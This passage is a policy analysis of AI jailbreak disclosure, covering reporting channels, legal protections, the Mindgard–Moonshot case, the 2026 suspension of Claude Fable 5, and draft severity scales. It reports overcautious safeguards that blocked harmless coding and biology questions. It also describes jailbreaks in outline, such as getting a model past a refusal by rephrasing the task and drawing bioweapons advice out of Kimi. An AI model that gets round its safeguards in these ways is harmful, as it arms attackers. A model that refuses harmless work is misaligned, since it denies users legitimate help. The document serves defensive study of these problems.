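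CERT/CC has already done this for jailbreaks. Its public note (Cullen, 2025) covers two jailbreaks, found by different people, that affected several companies' services. The affected companies changed their systems, and the note records what each company said and when. For example, CERT/CC notified the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, and DeepSeek's statement is dated 27 March. The note lists DeepSeek as unaffected by one of the jailbreaks and its status for the other as unknown.

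Developers in the Frontier Model Forum can also share reports with each other under its information-sharing agreement, without waiting for the finder to contact each of them. But outside researchers can't see whether they use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use it.

FLARE-AI is an open-source tool meant to help finders get their reports to the right recipients. Longpre and colleagues designed it with advice from CERT/CC, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The finder answers a few questions about the problem, and the tool then shows only the further questions that apply. Only six answers are required. She can send the finished report to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once, or download it and handle it herself. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the tool's release in July 2026 connected these reports to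 CERT/CC's coordination process.

A single form should save finders a lot of work, but recipients can still ignore it. SpaceXAI could have ignored a well-formatted report as easily as Barton-Cooper's email. Sending one report to many places could also put a working jailbreak in a public incident database, a risk that separate reports partly avoid. A finder who uses the form to report something dangerous should send the prompts only to people who can repair the models, and give everyone else a general description.

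Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would check who the finders are, have specialists assess the answers, and notify every affected developer and relevant government body at the same time. It would also set a limited embargo and help finders publish afterwards. Participating developers would pay for the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish figures on how often safeguards failed and how long repairs took.

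This is the most complete of the proposals, and its staff, unlike those running a developer's own programme, would have no product to protect. It would also have serious problems. A store of unfixed jailbreaks for all the leading models would be a very attractive target for thieves. Developers who fund it could threaten to leave if the figures embarrassed them. A company in China might not trust an American body with details of its weaknesses, although DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC suggests that some would at least answer.

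The clearinghouse could reduce the risk of theft by deleting prompts once the developers had confirmed a fix. A fee set by law and charged to every large developer would give the clearinghouse a more secure income than voluntary payments.

The US government has also created a clearinghouse, but it may not suit people who find jailbreaks. Anthropic says it will take part in an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, set up under section 2(d) of the executive order of 2 June 2026. In the same list of commitments, it separately promises to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, which suggests that the clearinghouse is mainly for software flaws, including those that AI models find. Anthropic doesn't mention any way for an outside researcher to submit a report or publish it later. Governments also sometimes keep flaws secret so their own agencies can exploit them,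 which is a good reason to have a body outside government as well.

### What the law allows

Testing a model's safeguards usually breaks the developer's terms of service, which forbid attempts to get harmful answers. The developer can close the researcher's account and may be able to sue her for breach of contract. For most researchers, losing an account is more likely than a lawsuit and may be enough to end a project.

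Criminal law is less clear. The main American computer misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people to enter a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a person does not break this law merely by misusing information she was entitled to obtain. The ruling helps a researcher who types requests into her own account, but it leaves open whether a safeguard counts as a barrier she had no right to pass.

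In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm and who use the results mainly to make products or their users safer. A researcher who reports a jailbreak privately has a good chance of meeting this description, and a better one than someone who posts a working prompt before telling the developer. Neither is fully protected, because the department can withdraw the policy, and it does not bind state prosecutors, foreign governments or companies that might sue.

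Copyright law is a further risk because it forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to protected works, including software. The US Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years. In 2024, researchers asked for one covering studies of bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The office recommended against it, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from this part of copyright law. If contracts and account bans are the main obstacles, developers can remove them without a change in the law.

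In a 2024 paper, *FLARE-AI*'s lead author, Shayne Longpre, and a large group of other researchers asked AI developers for a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the rules for disclosure. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, so that developers would not suspend researchers' accounts for the same work. To keep criminals from using these protections as cover, a trusted outside body could approve researchers in advance, or the developer could hear appeals from people whose accounts it had closed.

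Anthropic offers only partial protection to people who report jailbreaks. In its disclosure policy, it promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose flaws in good faith, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic also reserves the sole right to decide who acted in good faith, and its promise doesn't mention account suspensions. Participants in its biology bounty are better protected in practice, because Anthropic authorises them to attack a version of the model that it provides. People who find a jailbreak by accident or outside a programme have the least protection, although their reports may be just as useful.

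For some outputs, a promise from the developer isn't enough to protect a researcher. In many countries it is a crime to possess sexual images of children, including some AI-generated ones, whatever the reason for having them. A researcher who saves such an image as evidence may commit an offence, and so may the person who receives it in her report. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 systems they studied, the AI Incident Database, gave any guidance about this. Finders should describe the problem without attaching the image, and reporting forms should include this instruction before the request for evidence.

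Recent laws have done more to impose duties on developers than to protect the people who test their models. The July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that Illinois had made safety audits compulsory for the most advanced AI. Longpre and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as one of the first laws to require incident reports. They define an incident as a real-world event that has already caused harm or broken a rule, and a flaw as a weakness that may not have hurt anyone yet. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before any criminal does is a flaw, so a law that covers only incidents could miss the reports that would prevent the most harm.

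### Mindgard's unanswered report to Moonshot

A month after its work on ChatGPT became public, Mindgard reported a more serious problem to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. In July 2026, Mindgard's researchers had found a jailbreak that worked on Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), published on 30 September, was among the reports that followed.

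According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian account of the BBC's reporting, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and on 12 September published a blog post about the jailbreak that left out the essential details of the method. Mindgard says that Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment.

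Mindgard waited 47 days before publishing, which is close to CERT/CC's usual limit but only about half of Project Zero's. Because it left out the method, waiting longer would have protected people only slightly better. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, defended the decision on these grounds. Mindgard sells security testing and benefits from the attention, but it is hard to argue that a company that had ignored two emails deserved several more weeks before publication.

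Moonshot told the BBC that it valued outside contributions and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. It also said that its models generally had a high refusal rate for such requests in its own tests. A model can refuse most ordinary requests and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak, which is designed to get past refusals. The Israeli news site ynet reported that Moonshot had begun an internal inquiry and had criticised Mindgard for publishing. Știrile ProTV does not mention the criticism.

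Mindgard did not show that Kimi's answers about biological weapons would work in practice, so their danger is uncertain. It also said it was confident that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on Moonshot's computers and connect to the internet from there. Moonshot can fully fix that vulnerability because it controls those computers, but it can't fully fix the dangerous answers because anyone can download Kimi and run it elsewhere.

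The case supports the view that public pressure can move a developer even if the jailbreak prompt isn't published. It also suggests that the amount of pressure matters, because Moonshot apparently did not respond to the blog post but did respond to the BBC. Most people who find a jailbreak can't get the BBC to contact the developer for them. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI was at least as alarming, and he received only the automated reply.

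A coordinator could give ordinary finders some of the same influence. DeepSeek gave CERT/CC a statement within three weeks, and Moonshot left Mindgard's emails unanswered for seven weeks. The comparison proves little because it covers two companies and two jailbreaks. But a message from a recognised centre that will publish the company's response, or its failure to respond, is harder to dismiss than an email from a stranger who may be trying to sell something.

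Other finders decide on their own to stay silent, without a coordinator or contract. In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for posting his methods online, withheld one that he did not think was dangerous. Such caution is the recommended response to the unilateralist's curse, but it also shows how much currently depends on individual judgement. Withholding a jailbreak keeps it from the public, but the developer still needs to know about it to fix the flaw, and someone else may find the same method and publish it.

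## Rating severity: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anyone who finds or receives a jailbreak has to judge how dangerous it is. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed sharply about one, and as a result every user lost access to Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable AI models, for nearly three weeks. Anthropic and other large developers then began drafting shared scales for rating jailbreaks.

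### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Thursday, Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards, and Amazon had raised the matter with senior officials. Nobody has fully explained why Amazon was testing the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

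Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the response to Anthropic's Mythos model, largely because attacks using it could threaten the financial system. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy told him about the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Restricting one company's models could do little to address that concern.

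On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump had approved the decision. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable, even those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

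On 26 June, the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to be the "AI czar", gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks described the export controls as a reluctant step and hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reported that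 the government feared advanced cyber capabilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them".

Semafor reported another possible reason, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not say what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access with it and that it blocks use from inside China. The block doesn't rule out the suspicion, because a skilled group could connect through another country, but an unexplained suspicion is weak evidence that the group used the jailbreak.

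The suspicion would at least help explain the ban on foreigners. The ban was a poor way to contain the jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one, but it makes more sense as a response to foreign access.

Anthropic said on the day of the order that the authorities had not given it specific concerns. It later called the episode "a misunderstanding" and warned that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models, according to Security Point Break's *Week in review* (2026). If the standard is that a model must have no jailbreaks, Anthropic is probably right. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. But Sacks described a narrower demand, to fix one known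 jailbreak, and Anthropic did so within about two weeks.

The two sides also disagree about the talks. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it and had not heard of any national security threat beforehand. Both accounts could be partly true if long discussions ended in a short ultimatum. But *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports an Anthropic source's claim that Amodei spoke with the administration only after it had told the company that controls were coming.

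### What the Amazon report showed

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and says she was the only outside expert to read it. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with security flaws, some publicly known and others planted for the test. Fable refused to review the code for flaws but did much the same work when the researchers rephrased the task. After follow-up requests, it also wrote test scripts.

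Moussouris told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. According to Techzine, she believes no jailbreak occurred, because finding, fixing and testing flaws is standard defensive work. That goes too far, because the researchers had to get past a refusal. Her stronger argument, reported by Fortune (2026), is that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique. She also warned that the ban would hurt defenders more than attackers, who could turn to open-weight and Chinese models that the controls did not cover. More than a hundred security leaders, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the ban.

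Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reached a similar view after talking to technical staff involved in the dispute. He told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's tests support him. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable and wrote the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin.

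These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Because small models can find the same flaws, the tests don't show whether the technique would have got Fable to find flaws that only Fable or Mythos could find. A direct test would apply the technique to a set of these harder flaws. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but its published comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report.

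Government testing gives Anthropic some outside support. According to the company, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards for testing before broad release. This should allow some such disputes to happen before thousands of people depend on the model.

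### What the new classifier blocked

Anthropic trained a new classifier during the suspension and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Fable may answer, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic said only that CAISI had tested the safeguards and found them strong.

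When the classifier blocks a request, Fable tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so if it answers, the user may still get the output that led to the suspension. This is sensible if the aim is to restrict capabilities that only Fable has, but it also suggests that the fix did more to settle the dispute than to prevent attacks.

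Anthropic acknowledges that its fix, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how many more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. Resilient Cyber's article reports that using Fable to look for recent research on jailbreaks triggered the safeguards, and Fable switched the writer to Opus 4.8.

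The available numbers don't measure the added burden. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable passed requests to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, nobody outside the company had verified that figure. The average could also be low even if the model were almost useless to security professionals. If 4% of sessions involved security work and the classifier interrupted all of those and no others, the overall rate would be only 4%.

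An informal test on the website seconds0 found that Fable blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. Fable blocked all 15 high-school biology questions but none of those on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test used the pre-suspension version of Fable and mostly triggered its biology safeguards, so it can't show how the new cyber classifier affects programmers.

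*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as those of the previous model. If Anthropic is right, more than half of the previous model's blocks added little protection, though Anthropic may have needed several months of real use to learn which ones.

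### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been hard to resolve partly because developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were urgent, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. In July it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CJS was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

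An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
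| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4 and concerns skill in cyberattacks. Ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak can be very easy to use and still add nothing to an expert's abilities. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain because the attacker needs expertise to recognise the good ones.

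The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) cites one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4, a public prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack. An attack example that anyone can find in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

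If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Each extra point on the scale multiplies the risk, so if one point means three times the risk, two mean nine times. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, however many people have it, because multiplying zero still gives zero. Without a separate rule for this case, a useless but famous jailbreak could collect enough points to look serious.

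On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0, even though the technique was easy to use and newspapers had printed it. If an assessor saw even a small capability gain, scoring would continue, and the ease and publicity would count heavily. The distinction between no gain and a small gain therefore matters a great deal, but experts may find it hard to draw. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a study in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI changed the factors in one attack scenario, held a discussion, and then estimated again. Their confidence varied widely.

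Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals one critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. This rule offers some protection against a developer that wants to explain away a high score, but it doesn't help if the developer gives a low score to begin with.

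### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain depends on which tools attackers already have, so a jailbreak's rating can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Suppose a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell when no other tool could. An attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems, and the jailbreak would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that lets a model find the same flaw today gives an attacker nothing, because every security scanner already detects it. That jailbreak rates CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing.

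The Frontier Model Forum had recognised this difficulty earlier. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) noted that today's advanced capabilities may become common defensive practice.

### The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Forum published its own draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November 2026. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the draft before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the draft strikingly similar to Anthropic's scale. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company had worked on the draft.

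The framework groups its four scores under severity and likelihood. Each runs from 0 to 3.

| Group | Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | As capable in cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
| Severity | Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
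| Likelihood | Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Likelihood | Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The assessor combines the two groups into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. This could reduce the problem Anthropic's draft has with small gains, since a nearly useless jailbreak would no longer get a high rating just because it is easy to use and widely publicized.

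The Forum says that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still cause harm, and that developers should handle it under their usual policies and the ordinary ratings for software flaws. For example, a jailbroken model that helps somebody flood a website with traffic adds little if criminals already sell that service, but the attack would still harm the website's operator.

The two drafts also treat secrecy differently. Anthropic gives the lowest discoverability score to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and the highest to one that is very easy to find, but doesn't explain how to score a jailbreak that is both. The Forum bases its score on how hard the jailbreak is to find. This seems better, because other people can find an easy jailbreak even if the researcher who reported it keeps it secret.

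Assessors could partly measure this difficulty in money, as FAR.AI did for Grok 4.5 and Fable 5. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that the same search found a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278. Assessors would need to update such figures often, because better search tools would make the same jailbreak cheaper to find.

### The same finding with two audiences

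Suppose a researcher spends months and a large computing budget on finding a jailbreak. It helps attackers considerably, works for several related tasks and takes only moderate skill to use. She could report it privately to the developer, or post it online before there is a fix.

The table uses the Forum's range of 0 to 3 but adds the scores without giving capability gain its special role. The scores are invented, as are the cut-offs of 1–3 for low, 4–6 for medium, 7–9 for high and 10–12 for critical.

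| Score | Held by a trusted reporter | Posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Scope | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 (medium) | 9 (high) |

The jailbreak does the same thing in both cases, but posting it raises the rating by a level. If she waited to post it until a fix worked, the rating would be zero because the jailbreak would no longer give attackers any capability on that model.

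A one-level rise in the severity rating may greatly understate the effect of publication. In the invented example with four audiences, the public post created ten thousand times as many new attackers as telling the developer did. If each level means five times the risk, a one-level rise reflects only a tiny part of that difference. For a researcher deciding whether to publish, the change in rating is therefore a poor measure of the extra harm. These scales are better suited to helping a developer decide which reports to deal with first.

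### Developers that rate their own failures

Resilient Cyber objects that people will not fully trust a scale owned and maintained by the companies it covers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the Fable case, since it wanted its suspended model back and its own tests suggested that the jailbreak was trivial. Resilient Cyber would rather give the scale to an independent body, ideally OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is developing a broader rating system for AI flaws. The article's writer also has an interest, as he discloses that he is a founding member of that project.

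Developers do have good reasons to take part. They can examine the classifiers, reproduce the jailbreak safely and compare the results with what the model can do without safeguards. Outsiders can also check a claim about capability gain more easily than most safety claims, because they can give the same task to other models. The main problem arises when no outsider sees the task.

A practical rule would require independent confirmation whenever a developer rates a jailbreak of its own model as providing zero capability gain. This score most needs checking because it ends the assessment. The confirming body could keep the prompts secret and publish only whether it agreed.

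Even a trusted rating in June would not have shown whether Anthropic had refused a reasonable request or whether a Chinese group had used the jailbreak, though it might have shown whether other models could do the same. Neither draft specifies which level would justify a suspension by a government. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, but that promise commits only Anthropic.

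Software security professionals have already learned not to base decisions on a severity score alone. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a method that considers more of the circumstances. CVSS leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed to them. The jailbreak scales have a similar gap. A jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot, but neither scale includes a score for this difference.

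### Does a moving baseline excuse erosion?

If public tools keep improving, ratings can stay low while the total danger rises. Suppose public tools score 50 on an invented measure of attack capability, and assessors ignore gains of less than 3 points. A jailbreak that reaches 52 is rated zero. Other developers then see no reason to block capabilities up to 52, and the baseline rises to that level. After ten such rounds, attackers have tools at 70, although every jailbreak was rated zero.

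One company's poor safeguards can also lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at other companies. FAR.AI's search found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. If assessors count what attackers can easily get from a jailbroken Grok as an existing tool, they will rate jailbreaks of every other company's models as less severe, and the careful companies will have less reason to fix them.

The argument for a moving baseline is that it correctly measures the effect of one more jailbreak. Blocking an output that everyone can already get would inconvenience defenders and barely affect attackers, which was Moussouris's complaint about the suspension. Anthropic's scale rates individual findings, so it would be unfair to expect it to measure the danger of the whole field too.

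That defence works better for Log4Shell than for many other cases. Scanners now detect the flaw, so defenders have improved along with attackers. If a new open-weight model can write exploits for flaws that nobody has patched, the baseline rises because attackers have improved, and a lower rating doesn't mean anyone is safer. Assessors could distinguish these cases by recording why the gain fell to zero.

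They could also score each jailbreak against a fixed baseline, such as the tools that were public when the model was released. If jailbreaks kept scoring zero on the moving scale while scores on the fixed one rose, the erosion would be visible. FAR.AI has published another kind of fixed test, its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It lists attacks that any leading model should withstand, so a company can't excuse a failure by pointing out that a competitor's model fails too.

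### Publicity as part of severity

Because a public post raises the rating, a company could blame the researcher who published it for turning a medium-severity problem into a high-severity one, even if she had waited months for a reply. Axios reported in June that the dispute had raised a broader question about whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. Researchers who already fear legal trouble may not want a severity score to reflect their conduct.

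Publicity increases the danger, so leaving it out of the scale would make the scale less accurate. But the score measures how easily attackers can get the method, not who is at fault. The developer's delay may have contributed as much as the post, so a published rating could include the date of the first report.

The scale could also give researchers a reason to publish jailbreaks instead of reporting them confidentially. A jailbreak gets a lower score while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a busy developer may give it lower priority. If the reporter publishes it, the score rises and the repair becomes urgent. Bounties that pay by severity would strengthen this incentive, because they would pay less for a confidential report than the jailbreak's full danger warranted.

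Developers can avoid the problem by setting repair deadlines and rewards according to how dangerous a jailbreak would be if it leaked. The Forum makes this easier by grouping severity and likelihood separately, so a developer can base the reward on severity and speed up the repair if the likelihood rises.

Other scoring systems ignore whether a jailbreak has been made public. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25% of its score on the share of tested vendors affected, 15% on the share of tested models affected, 30% on the range of subjects and 30% on how dangerous the outputs are. But it also has no term for what attackers could do without the jailbreak, so a jailbreak that gives them new capabilities can score the same as one whose outputs are already widely available.

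### From cyberattacks to biology

Anthropic and the Forum designed their scales for cyberattacks, and some of their assumptions fit biology badly. Anthropic's highest score for capability gain goes to outputs that match experts or speed them up. In biology, helping a novice get close to the level of an ordinary specialist might be worse, because it could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a pandemic.

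Breadth is also less important. A jailbreak that works for only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which is reasonable when the damage is limited to one product. But one set of instructions for a dangerous pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's rules let an assessor raise the final level, but a scale that needs an exception for its most dangerous cases is a poor fit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains are still dangerous.

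The baseline also changes differently, because public instructions for a pathogen don't lead to a quick patch. If capability gain fell, that would mostly mean more people already had the dangerous information.

*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN extended its scoring to chemical and biological threats, illicit drugs and copyright violations, with a separate module for each that measures how much prohibited content the model produces. Separate modules are a good idea, but the amount of prohibited content is a poor measure of danger. A long answer about a familiar poison could score higher than a short answer that supplies one missing step in a pathogen protocol, though that step might be the only part an attacker could not find elsewhere.

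Developers could keep the same four questions for biology but change what counts as a high score, giving more weight to help for novices and to the worst possible outcome. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic knowingly blocked many legitimate biology questions because misuse could be catastrophic. A biology scale should reflect the same judgement, so that even a small, uncertain capability gain leads to a quick repair.
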